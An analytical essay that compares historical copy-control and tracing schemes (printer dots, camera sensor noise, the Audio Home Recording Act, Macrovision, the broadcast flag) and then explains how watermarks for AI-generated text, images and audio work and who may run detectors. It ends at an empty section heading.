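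They concluded that planting a fingerprint without leaving a trace is much harder than people had thought. That makes forgery less worrying than Schneier feared, but to expose it, the accused must suspect the forgery, find the right pictures and hire an expert. An innocent person who has deleted old photographs may have nothing to test. Others have developed ways to suppress a picture's fingerprint to protect the photographer's anonymity, as Richter's program does for printed pages.

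### What the lack of an agreement cost

The cameras people owned already had sensor fingerprints when the Binghamton engineers published their method, so investigators could also use it on older pictures. The method did not require manufacturers' agreement, and customers could not avoid the fingerprint by choosing another brand.

A sensor-noise fingerprint, unlike the printer dots, contains no serial number, and no manufacturer keeps a list of fingerprints, so police need the camera itself or other pictures from it. The method works best once there is a suspect, or when investigators want to show that two pictures came from the same camera even if they cannot name its owner. Someone could also use it to link an anonymous account to one that carries a person's name.

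Manufacturers also have no duty to keep the fingerprint readable. They change their image processing to make better pictures, and they don't have to tell forensic laboratories. Loison and colleagues found that scores for the same iPhone model varied between software versions, so an update can make an old error rate unreliable without changing the sensor. To measure the new rate, an examiner needs pictures from many phones of the same model with the same software. The manufacturer could easily supply these, but no agreement or law requires it to. Cameras that sign their pictures don't depend on sensor noise, which is an accident of manufacturing, but the maker has to build the signing in.

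## Copy controls required by law before AI

Camera makers have no duty to keep a sensor's fingerprint readable, but makers of home recorders and televisions have faced copy-control requirements in the United States. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to build them to follow a copy-control signal, and in 1998 it required the same for analogue video recorders. A federal agency issued a similar order for digital televisions in 2003. A bill proposed in 2002 would have covered almost every digital device on sale.

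None of these signals was a robust watermark. A recorder could still copy the programme if it was built to ignore the signal or if a separate box stripped the signal out, so the owners of music and films needed every manufacturer to cooperate.

### Digital audio tape and the computer exemption

Electronics companies began selling digital audio recorders to the public in the 1980s. Unlike analogue recordings, which gained hiss each time a copy was copied, digital recordings could be copied again and again with almost no loss. Songwriters and music publishers sued Sony over digital audio tape in 1990, and the next year the music and electronics industries took a joint deal to Congress. The bill's sponsor calls it a historic compromise in the record of an October 1991 U.S. Senate hearing, *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1991* (1991).

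The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, reprinted in Stanford's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, gave record companies a limit on copying and a royalty. In return, it protected manufacturers from copyright suits over the recorders they sold, and customers from suits over copying music for noncommercial use.

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required every digital audio recorder sold to consumers to use the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) or an equivalent. SCMS relies on a code stored alongside the music that shows whether anyone claims copyright and whether the recording is an original or a copy. A recorder can copy a copyrighted original, but it labels the result as a copy and blocks copying of any recording that already has that label. The owner of a CD could therefore make any number of copies from the disc, but nobody could copy those copies. The Act also banned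 devices and services whose main purpose or effect was to get around the system, with damages of up to $2,500 per device.

The royalty was 2% of a recorder's wholesale price and 3% of the price of blank tapes and discs. Two-thirds of the money went to performers and the owners of recordings, and the rest to songwriters and publishers. The royalty on a single recorder was capped at $8, so it was the same for a recorder with a wholesale price of $1,000 as for one at $400.

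The Act exempted professional equipment, dictation machines and answering machines. It covered only devices whose recording function was designed or marketed primarily for copying music, which left out personal computers.

Few people bought the recorders that the Act did cover. By 1995 record executives had pronounced dead one of the new formats, the digital compact cassette, and royalties were disappointing. The Act probably did little to cause this, since the royalty was small and the copy limit did not affect ordinary home taping. People who wanted digital copies soon made them on computers, which did not have to check any codes.

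The RIAA sued Diamond Multimedia under this Act in 1998 over the Rio, a pocket MP3 player. In June 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to halt sales. Judge O'Scannlain (1999) explained in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* that a covered recorder must be able to copy a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that holds only sounds and information incidental to them. The Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which did not qualify because it also holds programs and other data. The Rio also could not record a broadcast, because it accepted files only from a computer.

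The trial judge had worried that this reading would make the Act ineffective, because any recorder could escape regulation if the music passed through a computer first. O'Scannlain conceded that this might be true, but wrote that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". A Senate report had stated that the typical personal computer would not count as a digital audio recorder. MP3 files generally carried no SCMS codes, and under the Act's technical rules a Rio with SCMS would have labelled each uncoded file an original, which other recorders could then copy. The actual Rio could not send its files to any other device, so it allowed less copying than a compliant one would have.

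The ruling left the music industry to seek by agreement, through SDMI, what the Act did not require.

### Video recorders and a signal already in use

Video recorders responded to a copy-control signal before any law required them to. The company Macrovision sold film studios a signal that disrupts automatic gain control, the circuit that keeps a recorder's recording level steady. A television shows the original tape normally, but a copy plays back with a badly distorted picture. By 2000, according to Macrovision, more than 1.8 billion cassettes carried the signal and every major Hollywood studio used it.

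Under this arrangement, a manufacturer could lawfully sell a recorder that ignored the signal, and other companies could sell "black boxes" that removed it, as Macrovision pointed out in a press release, DVD Review's *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard* (1998). Congress closed this gap for recorders in section 1201(k) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and dealt with the boxes in other parts of section 1201.

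The law, as given in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, gave manufacturers 18 months, until April 2000, to comply. After that, a new VHS recorder that received the copy-control signal had to either refuse to record or make a copy that played back with a distorted picture. The law also immediately barred manufacturers from redesigning a model that already responded to the signal so that it no longer did.

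The rule exempted professional recorders, second-hand machines, and anything a camcorder recorded through its own lens. It also exempted recorders in the declining Beta format until Americans bought 1,000 of them in a year. It did not cover digital devices, including computers.

Congress also limited how studios could use the signal. They could use it on prerecorded tapes and pay-per-view films. On subscription channels they could block only copies of a viewer's recording, and on free broadcasts they could not block copying. A studio that broke these limits risked damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation. Senator John Ashcroft, in the Congressional Record's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), welcomed the protection this gave to home taping.

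Neither chamber's bill had contained the provision. Negotiators added it while reconciling the two versions, and several members stressed its narrow scope. Ashcroft called it a "single, very limited, and carefully defined mandate". Senators Orrin Hatch and Patrick Leahy both said that it set no precedent for computers or software. Another clause in section 1201 says that manufacturers otherwise need not design products to respond to any particular protection measure, so SDMI and the film studios had to seek detectors through agreements and licences.

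There is little sign that manufacturers resisted the video rule. The main reason, which Senate Commerce Committee chairman Ernest Hollings gave at a 2002 hearing, was that industry had already agreed on the Macrovision standard and Congress then validated the agreement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protecting Content in a Digital Age*, 2006). The engineering problems had also been solved. Bliley (1998), in *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, recalled that a widely used analogue scheme would have caused visible faults on some televisions if its owner had not worked with electronics makers to modify it. Manufacturers that complied had no reason to fear rivals whose machines copied rented films, because the law bound those rivals too. The rule also took little from viewers, who could still tape ordinary television.

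Section 1201(k) is weak evidence that a law can create a working scheme, because studios and manufacturers had already built this one without being legally required to. The law mainly stopped anyone from leaving it.

### The 2002 bill for every digital device

Hollings cited the Macrovision rule as a precedent for a much broader one. At the February 2002 hearing he said that 80% of Americans could get broadband but only 10 to 12% subscribed. He blamed a lack of good films and programmes online, which studios held back for fear of piracy. He and Senator Ted Stevens planned a bill that would set the industries a deadline to agree on copy protection, then require all consumer devices to comply. If the talks failed, the government's own engineers would step in.

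The trade magazine TWICE reported that most witnesses accepted the need to stop overt piracy. Electronics companies and consumer groups objected to any system that would interfere with lawful home recording. Senator John McCain, the committee's former chairman, was wary of proposals that would have the government pick technological winners and losers.

Hollings introduced the bill that March as the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. It would have covered any hardware or software that could reproduce copyrighted works in digital form, but it never came to a vote.

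When Congress named Macrovision in the 1998 law, studios already used it and recorders already responded to it. In 2002 there was no such technology, so the precedent did not really fit, and Hollings himself complained that the industries had negotiated for years with little to show for it. A narrower 1996 proposal for digital recorders, which computer companies had rejected, had also stalled. *An Overview of Multimedia Content Protection in Consumer Electronics Devices* (Eskicioglu and Delp, 2001) recounts that the proposal got as far as a draft Video Home Recording Act but never reached Congress because the talks dragged on.

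### The broadcast flag

Meanwhile, American television was moving from analogue to digital broadcasting. Film studios and broadcasters asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, to protect digital programmes from mass copying over the internet. They argued that the best programmes would otherwise move to pay television. Thousands of people wrote to oppose the idea. Critics argued that the threat was overstated, since few people could yet send such large files, and that a rule would be costly, ineffective and bad for innovation.

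The FCC adopted the broadcast flag rule in November 2003. It conceded that the threat of indiscriminate redistribution was not imminent but wanted to act before it arrived. The flag was a short digital code in the broadcast. Any device made on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts had to recognise the flag and prevent indiscriminate redistribution of the programme. Broadcasters could choose whether to use the flag, according to Converge Digest. The rule did not cover sets people already owned or products without a digital tuner, including many computers and DVD players. Two commissioners dissented in part because the rule let broadcasters flag programmes already in the public domain.

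Nine library and consumer groups sued. To show that the rule would harm someone, they described a librarian at North Carolina State University who helped a professor put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show on a password-protected site for students. The court accepted that the flag would probably block this use of the clips, which nobody disputed was lawful.

In May 2005 the court struck the rule down, less than two months before manufacturers had to comply. FindLaw's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* gives the reasoning. Congress had never specifically authorised such a rule, so the FCC relied on its "ancillary" power to fill gaps. It can use that power only if the subject falls within its general remit, which is communication by wire or radio, and the rule helps it perform a duty that Congress has given it. The FCC argued that a television always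 falls within its remit because it is apparatus for receiving communications. The judges held that this is true only while the set is receiving a broadcast. The flag took effect only after the broadcast was over, so the rule fell outside the FCC's remit.

The judges also read a 1962 law on television tuners as confirming that Congress had never given the FCC power over what viewers do with a programme after receiving it. Hollings had cited the same law in 2002 as proof that mandates work. Both readings are reasonable, since Congress passed that mandate itself.

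The court did not rule on the groups' other objections, so the case did not settle whether the flag would have worked or conflicted with copyright law. Electronics companies had already begun building compliant devices, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The broadcasters' trade body said it would ask Congress to authorise the flag, according to TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*. Congress considered drafts but passed none. Stations completed the switch to digital in 2009 without a flag and continued to show major sports and drama, which counts against the prediction that the best programmes would leave broadcast television.

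### Coverage, prior use and authority

| Rule | Devices covered | Signal already in wide use? | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | Consumer digital audio recorders, but not computers or MP3 players | No, because few people owned such recorders | Held |
| Section 1201(k), 1998 | Analogue video recorders, but not digital devices | Yes | Held |
| Hollings bill, 2002 | Nearly all digital hardware and software | No, and nobody had chosen one | Never became law |
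| Broadcast flag, 2003 | New devices with a digital television tuner | No | Failed in court |

Valid legal authority was necessary but not sufficient. The audio law had it but still failed to control copying, because people copied on machines the law did not cover. The video law covered the machines people used to copy tapes.

Wider coverage would have fixed the audio law in theory, but broader rules meet more political opposition. Leaving out computers helped make the 1992 and 1998 laws acceptable, while including them turned the computer industry against the 1996 draft and the 2002 bill. Lawmakers could therefore pass a narrow rule that new products would soon bypass, or propose a broad one that was unlikely to pass.

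Prior use seems the best single explanation for the video rule's success, though four cases are too few to separate its effect from that of other advantages, such as having few manufacturers and a mature product. The product's maturity also gave the rule a short useful life. Section 1201(k) is still law, but the last known manufacturer of VHS recorders stopped making them in 2016.

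## Features that went with survival, adoption and legal force

The American copy-control rules all tried to limit home copying by regulating what devices could do, so comparing them only with one another reveals little about tracing schemes or schemes that no law required. A wider comparison adds the music watermark, DVD encryption, printer dots, sensor noise and Blu-ray's watermark. It leaves out the Hollings bill because nobody built a product to comply with it.

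In the table, a scheme survived if it kept working despite people who wanted to remove it. It was widely adopted if it covered most of the devices used for the activity it targeted. Legal force means the law, licence or court practice supporting it.

| | Music watermark | DVD encryption | Printer dots | Sensor noise | Blu-ray watermark | Digital tape | Video recorders | Broadcast flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
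| Survived? | No | Partly | Yes | Weakening | Partly | No | Yes | Never tested |
| Wide adoption? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by nature | Licensed players only | No | Yes | No |
| Legal force | Threat of a lawsuit | Licence and statute | No known law | Evidence in court | Licence | Statute | Statute | Struck down |
| Who pays | Player makers, buyers | Buyers | Printer owners, unknowingly | Nobody | Buyers | Makers, buyers | People copying tapes | Makers, viewers |
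| Who gains | Labels | Studios; makers get films | Central banks; makers avoid bans | Investigators | Studios; makers get films | Music industry; makers avoid lawsuits | Studios | Studios, broadcasters |
| Who must agree | Over 200 members, almost unanimously | Three industries, then each licensee | A few makers in one trade body | Nobody | Each licensee | Two industries, then Congress | Studios and makers, then Congress | A regulator |
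| Before or after unmarked products? | After | Before | Early | From the start | After | Before | After | After |
| Blocks or traces | Blocks | Blocks | Traces | Traces | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Who holds the detector | Player owners | Player owners | Police; since 2005, anyone | Examiners | Player owners | Recorder owners | Recorder owners | Owners of new sets |
| One break defeats all? | Yes, no repair | Yes, no repair | Partly | No, but updates can hide it | Yes, discs sold stay exposed | Yes, no repair | Yes, no repair | Probably |
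| Missing mark means | Old song, so play it | No lock, so play it | Another kind of printer, or masked dots | Very little | Play it | Treat it as an original | Record it | Share it |

Some of these scores could reasonably be different. DVD encryption gets "partly" because it failed in 1999 but its licence continued to control who could build players. A reader who cares only about the encryption would score it "no".

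In all six blocking schemes, unmarked items play or copy freely, because people had to be able to use their old recordings and their own home videos. This feature can't explain why some of the six did better than others. It does let an attacker defeat any of the five signal and watermark schemes just by making a marked item look unmarked. Encryption is stronger against this attack, because damaging an encrypted film does not make it watchable.

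The table also can't separate blocking from who held the detector, because customers held it in every blocking scheme and investigators held it at first in both tracing schemes.

### Four rules from the main cases

The music watermark, DVD encryption, printer dots and sensor noise suggest four rules:

- The bargain rule: makers build in a mark when doing so brings them something they want or costs them no customers.
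- The timing rule: a scheme covers most of the market if it arrives before unmarked products are common, and otherwise does not.
- The detector rule: if customers own the detector, outsiders will break the mark and the break will work for everyone. If investigators keep the detector, the mark stays useful.
- The binding rule: a scheme stays useful over the years if an agreement, contract or law binds the makers.

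Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft (2002) supplied much of the reasoning behind the bargain rule in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" for the networks through which people share copied files, from floppy disks passed between friends to online file sharing. They contrasted watermark detectors, which only take features away from a player, with encryption systems. A player with an encryption system can still play every unprotected copy from the darknet, as well as new releases that other machines cannot open. Electronics makers therefore signed the DVD licence but had little reason to finish the music watermark.

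No agreement requires phone makers to keep the sensor noise pattern readable, and their software has made it less reliable, which fits the binding rule.

### Testing the rules on four other schemes

Applying each rule to the other four schemes gives 16 predictions. The table lists a prediction as untested if events did not fairly test it.

| Rule | Blu-ray watermark | Digital tape | Video recorders | Broadcast flag |
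|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Timing | Hit | Miss | Miss | Untested |
| Detector | Hit | Untested | Hit | Untested |
| Binding | Hit | Miss | Hit | Untested |

Nine of the predictions were right, three were wrong and four were untested. Coin tosses would get nine or more of the 12 tested predictions right about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the predictions come from only four schemes and a single fact often settles several of them.

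The bargain rule gave the correct result in all four cases. Blu-ray makers accepted the watermark detector because they needed the licence to play films. The makers of digital tape recorders accepted copy limits in return for protection from copyright lawsuits, and video recorder makers lost few customers by obeying Macrovision's signal. The broadcast flag offered television makers nothing that their customers wanted. Some built it in while the flag rule stood, but it did not spread voluntarily after the court struck that rule down.

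*A Postmortem of the Digital Television Broadcast Flag* (2005) reports that CBS tried to strike a bargain in late 2002 by threatening to stop digital broadcasts unless the FCC imposed a flag by the following summer. The summer passed without a rule, and the broadcasts continued. Film studios could make a similar threat work before the DVD launch because nobody owned a DVD player yet and the studios could wait.

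The same article shows that the FCC had its own stake in the flag. Once stations had switched to digital, the FCC could auction the frequencies they gave up, and Congress expected the sale to raise more than $6 billion. A shortage of digital programmes would have delayed the switch, so the FCC was not a neutral judge of whether studios needed protection.

Digital tape accounts for two of the three misses. The copy limit arrived while digital recorders were rare, and a statute bound every manufacturer, so both the timing rule and the binding rule predicted success. The scheme failed because people copied music on computers, which the law did not cover. The timing rule predicts that failure only if computers count as unmarked products that were already common in 1992. Nobody applying the rule then would have counted them, because hardly any home computer could store a whole CD of uncompressed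 music.

The third miss is that the timing rule fails for video recorders. Studios began using Macrovision's signal in the mid-1980s, when millions of homes already had recorders. The signal still worked because it disrupted a circuit that most of those machines already contained, which in effect served as the detector.

The timing rule's only hit is also debatable. Blu-ray's watermark reached players about six years after the first discs and covers only licensed players, while people can watch copied films on computers, phones and media boxes. If only licensed players counted, this case would be a miss.

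A better rule might be that a scheme covers the market only if people have no unmarked way to do the same thing, now or soon. This explains digital tape, for which computers became an unmarked alternative, and video recorders, which had no such alternative for years. Printer dots fit less well, since a forger who knows about them can use an inkjet, and EFF knows of no serial-number code on most home inkjet pages. The revised rule was also drawn from the same cases it explains, so it has no successful predictions yet.

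### Pairs that differ in few respects

Studios and record labels ran the DVD and music schemes in the same years, under the same American anti-circumvention law, and outsiders broke both. DVD encryption still spread around the world, while the music industry's Phase II never started, so the law alone cannot explain the difference.

EFF, which campaigned against copy protection for a decade and a half, wrote that industry insiders know that copy-protection technology, or DRM, "is irrelevant, but DRM law is everything". This pair counts against that strong claim, because the music watermark had the same law behind it and failed. The claim fits the DVD better, because encryption gave the law something to enforce. Section 1201 banned the tool a company needed to build a player from leaked keys, but selling an ordinary MP3 player broke no law.

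Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar, compared the music watermark, DVD encryption and the broadcast flag at greater length in a 2007 book. According to Garth Mashmann's review of *Wired Shut*, Gillespie blamed the music failure on members with conflicting aims and on a culture that had already taken to file sharing. The studios had an easier task because they designed their encryption before releasing any digital films. Gillespie concluded that such a system needs a working technology, commercial agreements and the force of law. Digital tape had all three and still failed, so these conditions are not enough when people can switch to another machine. Mashmann also writes that the film industry's system made piracy "virtually impossible", which is hard to reconcile with DeCSS.

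The table omits another difference between the DVD and music schemes, which is that a song was small enough to send over a telephone line and a film was not. Biddle and colleagues argued that the strength of a lock matters less than how easily copies travel. Even a lock that one person can break for everyone is highly effective if people share files only within small, separate groups, while even a sophisticated lock is useless if copies reach everyone instantly. In 2002 they judged online sharing excellent for music, but thought that only a very determined or price-sensitive person would download a film instead of renting it for a few dollars. Part of the DVD's advantage over the music watermark may therefore have been temporary.

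Comparing the music watermark with Blu-ray's removes some of these differences. Verance supplied both, the first for SDMI's first phase and the second for Blu-ray players. Both plans needed a detector in each player and let unmarked files play. In 2001 a company could sell a music player without any label's permission, but in 2012 it needed a licence from the body that controlled the encryption to sell a Blu-ray player legally. Manufacturers left the music scheme unfinished but built the Blu-ray detector. This is the best support for the bargain rule, although Verance also had a decade to improve its technology, and a film with a watermark but no encryption is easier to judge than a compressed song.

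The main difference between printer dots and sensor noise is that printer makers agreed to add the dots, while phone makers made no agreement about the noise. The agreement has kept the dots readable, but the sensor pattern is readable only if phone makers' software leaves enough of it in the image.

### What experts predicted in 2002 and 2003

Biddle and colleagues predicted that manufacturers would not deploy watermark detectors widely unless legislation forced them to. They were right about music players but only half right about Blu-ray, where a licence required the detector and no statute mentioned it.

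They also thought mandatory detectors would fail, because outsiders would extract the secret keys and customers would not replace working hardware every time that happened. They wrote that the hardware "would be ineffective within days of deployment". The United States never fully tested this prediction, because the Hollings bill died in Congress and a court struck down the broadcast flag. The closest test was Blu-ray's watermark. Companies were advertising programs to remove it by the mid-2010s, so outsiders did attack it, but apparently over years rather than days. Licensed players also kept checking for the mark, so the claim that such schemes were "doomed to failure" was too strong.

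Biddle and colleagues were more cautious about tracing. They thought that marking each customer's copy with a different code had fewer technical problems than putting detectors in players, because the publisher could keep the method and keys secret. But customers could compare copies to find the marks, marking each copy separately would be expensive, and a court might doubt a statistical match. They said it remained to be seen whether the marks would deter anyone. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that Hollywood studios use watermarks to trace leaked films to a specific copy and so to the person or company responsible. A studio that sends a few hundred copies to reviewers and distributors avoids much of the cost that worried Biddle and colleagues, but this doesn't show whether the method would be practical for copies sold to millions of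 people.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) predicted that sellers competing with free copies would probably earn more from unprotected files, because restrictions make the paid version worse. This was right about music downloads, and by 2009 Apple's iTunes store was selling songs without copy protection. It was wrong about films, which studios still encrypt on discs and in streaming services.

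Cormac Herley, also at Microsoft, made a more theoretical argument in *Why Watermarking is Nonsense* (2002). Attackers had easily broken early watermarks, and designers had responded with marks that survived many changes, such as compression. Herley called this an illusion of progress. A robust mark protects versions of a song that are similar to the original, but an attacker needs only one version outside that range that people still want. The designer therefore has to protect every valuable version, including ones nobody thought to test.

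In the dispute over SDMI's expert listeners, the industry and the researchers disagreed about which altered recordings people would still value. Blu-ray's watermark later survived an unusually wide range of alterations, including recording through a microphone in a cinema, but programs to remove it still appeared. Herley was right about determined attackers, but a breakable mark can still be useful. Printer dots have never been very resistant to removal, yet they still lead police to forgers who have not thought about them.

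Pierre Moulin, an engineer at the University of Illinois, replied in *Comments on "Why Watermarking is Nonsense"* (2003). Moulin stressed the role of secret keys, analysing a detector that shares a key with the program that adds the mark but not with the attacker. The reply also discusses how much computation a detector needs to find a known mark after unknown changes to the file. Biddle and colleagues had already noted that a detector may have to search through too many possibilities to find a heavily altered mark.

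Moulin's condition holds for a tracing scheme in which an investigator keeps the key. The condition is hard to maintain in a blocking scheme, where every player on sale contains the secret. Secrecy alone is not enough either, since SDMI's contestants got attacks on all four watermarks past the oracles without any keys.

### Which rules survive the objections

The eight schemes are a small sample, and they overlap. The same film studios took part in DVD encryption, Blu-ray and the broadcast flag, and Verance worked on two of the watermarks. Six of the eight concerned entertainment, mostly in the United States. Changing one or two scores in the test would noticeably change the count, and the digital tape case alone produced most of the misses.

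Hindsight is a more serious problem. Anyone writing rules about these schemes today knows how all eight ended, so holding four back isn't a true blind test. The bargain rule is especially easy to fit to known outcomes, because an analyst can usually find something that makers gained from any scheme they adopted. Forecasts from 2002 don't have this problem. That year, four years before Blu-ray went on sale, Biddle and colleagues argued that makers would avoid detectors that only removed features. Later events mostly matched their argument, though it overlooked licences, and this is stronger evidence for the bargain rule than the rule's four correct predictions.

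The evidence does not support the timing rule, which failed two of its three tests and passed the third only under some ways of counting devices. Arriving late did hurt the music watermark, but its problem was that people could keep using players and files outside the scheme.

The binding rules in the video recorder law and the DVD and Blu-ray licences kept schemes working after outsiders had found ways around the mark, but only on the machines they covered. The tape law was just as binding on the manufacturers it covered, but it had no effect on computers.

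The detector rule is the best supported of the four for blocking schemes. Attackers got past the music watermark, DVD encryption and Blu-ray's watermark, and companies sold boxes that stripped Macrovision's signal. Felten concluded in *How Watermarks Fail* (Princeton CITP, 2006) that watermarks do not suit copy protection, because copy protection needs either a detector in every device, which owners can examine, or a different mark for every customer.

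The other half of the detector rule, that marks last when investigators keep the detector, is less certain because none of the four test schemes was a tracing scheme that could test it. Felten's ranking also contradicts a simple preference for tracing. Felten ranks a single mark in every copy, read by a detector that the public never gets, as the strongest arrangement. Separate marks for each customer rank below a shared mark that players check, because customers can compare their copies, and they rank last if everyone knows how to read them. Biddle and colleagues considered the same weakness but still found separate marks less problematic than detectors in players.

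Printer dots have been in Felten's weakest category since EFF published the DocuColor code in 2005, but they still work. The ranking concerns attackers who are trying to remove a mark, and most people who print a page are not trying to remove one. A tracing scheme can be useful by catching careless offenders, but carelessness doesn't help a blocking scheme, because a copy made by one expert can reach everyone else.

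Secrecy also distorts this evidence. Manufacturers marked printed pages for more than a decade before the public heard of it, so other tracing schemes may have worked well without coming to light. Others may have failed, and neither police nor manufacturers would have had a reason to publish the failure. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the known examples can't be used to estimate how often tracing succeeds.

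Because of the central banks' role, the dots do not show that manufacturers would agree to a tracing scheme for anyone with less power over them. Governments could plausibly restrict colour copiers, police everywhere wanted to catch forgers, and hardly anyone defends counterfeiting. A record label had none of these advantages, and neither would a regulator whose goals the makers' home governments did not share. Without the dots, the case for lasting tracing marks rests on film studios' tracing of leaks, whose success rate outsiders cannot check, and on sensor noise, which is becoming less reliable. There is still a sound technical reason to keep the detector private.

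## Watermarks in AI-generated text, images and sound

An AI company runs the software that produces its content, so it can mark every item before anyone outside has a copy. Google has marked its AI output this way since 2023 with a family of watermarks called SynthID. By late 2026 several competitors had adopted SynthID or built their own watermarks.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A watermark uses a secret rule to influence this draw, for example by favouring "large" over "big". A reader won't notice a single choice like this, but someone who knows the rule can look for its effect over many of them.

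John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known version in 2023. A secret key splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, and the software adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token before it draws the next token. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that the lists change with the preceding tokens in the original scheme, while a later variant keeps one pair of lists throughout. The bonus multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by e^δ, so a δ of 0.62 would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

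The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out which tokens in a passage were green, counts them, and calculates a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what unmarked text should contain, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) states the formula's assumption that each token in unmarked text lands on the green list with probability γ, independently of the others.

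In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.5, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z = 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would reach 130 green tokens about once in 75,000 passages. The detector reports a mark when z passes a threshold. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (November 2026), a paper on AI agents that work with both images and text, still uses this test.

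Text marks are weak in short, repetitive or predictable passages. For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows only with the square root of the length. A 50-token passage that is also 65% green scores about 2.1, and unmarked text scores that high about once in 60 passages. Repeated phrases break the coin-toss assumption, because ten copies of a sentence are closer to one set of tosses than to ten. A model reproducing a quotation or a phone number has no choice of words, so that text cannot carry a mark. A larger bonus would make the mark easier to find, but it would also push the model towards green words that fit badly.

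Google's text watermark, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2024, uses a knockout tournament instead of a fixed bonus. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, and the key decides which one wins. In the version Google deployed, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million marked and unmarked replies from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference. This is strong evidence that the mark does not harm the product, but the trial did not test whether the mark survives editing.

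### Marks trained into pictures and sound

For pictures, Google's engineers trained two neural networks together. An encoder adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, and a decoder decides whether the pattern is there. During training, software crops, compresses or recolours the picture before the decoder sees it. Gowal and colleagues write the goal as choosing an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise

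E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a random edit, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The two terms penalise missed marks and false alarms. The condition on the right limits the visible difference d between the original and marked pictures to ε. Raising ε gives a sturdier but more visible mark. A hidden message, such as a code for the model or customer that made the picture, uses up part of the difference that ε allows. The version Google offers to partners carries 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

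SynthID adds its mark to a finished picture, as the copyright marks of the 1990s did with the works they protected. Google could have built the mark into the generation of the picture, which can leave quality untouched, but that kind of mark is specific to one model, and Google wanted a single detector for every model it would release. SynthID therefore gives up part of the advantage that AI marks could have over the older copyright marks. It keeps another part because Google never releases the unmarked original of a picture, whereas contestants in the music industry's 2000 challenge could compare the same song with and without its mark. Partners who run the encoder themselves do see both versions.

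Gowal and colleagues found invisibility the hardest watermark requirement to measure. They showed people 1,000 AI-made pictures, some marked and some not, and collected 10,000 ratings for each of several watermarks. The standard automatic measures of picture quality agreed poorly with these ratings. The partner version of SynthID added visible flaws least often. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white images were especially hard to mark because their flat areas have little detail to hide a pattern in.

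Audio marks work on the same principle, with an encoder that adds a signal too faint for people to hear.

### Who marks, and who may check

Google reported over 20 billion marked items when it added image checks to its Gemini app in late 2025. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 180 billion images and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio, by October 2026. Nvidia was an early partner, for videos from its Cosmos model, and OpenAI adopted SynthID in May 2026. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao.

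Google released its detector much more slowly than its marks. In May 2025 it let journalists, media professionals and researchers join a waiting list. A year later it still offered no public programming interface, because scans that were too easy to run could help people trying to defeat the mark (*Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, 2026). On 7 October 2026 Google opened a free detection website to everyone.

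Google's detection site reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, notes that it covers more than the older checkers, since Gemini reads only Google's marks and OpenAI's page reads only OpenAI's. Users must sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. Simons criticised the sign-in requirement as a barrier to checking, but it also lets Google notice or limit someone who submits thousands of altered versions of one picture.

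The public site is therefore an oracle that attackers can query. It is better protected than a detector built into a music player, because attackers cannot take it apart and Google can change it at any time.

Google also sells businesses a content detection service that covers other companies' models. According to InfoQ (2026), it looks for telltale noise and pixel patterns, so its result for an unmarked picture is a statistical guess. Such detectors seldom identify which model made a picture, and Gowal and colleagues consider them generally less reliable than watermarks.

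Watermarks for text came after those for images and sound. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced an invisible mark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The mark starts in the European Union, where the law requires a machine-readable mark, and business customers elsewhere can opt in. Anthropic has announced a text mark built on Google's method, which Google has published as open-source software. Google's public website does not check text.

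OpenAI had a working text watermark years earlier but held it back, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024. The newspaper also reported that in an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said the watermark would put them off. People who hand in ChatGPT's writing as their own have an obvious reason to prefer an unmarked rival, while few people who make pictures have a similar reason to avoid watermarks.

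### What the tests found

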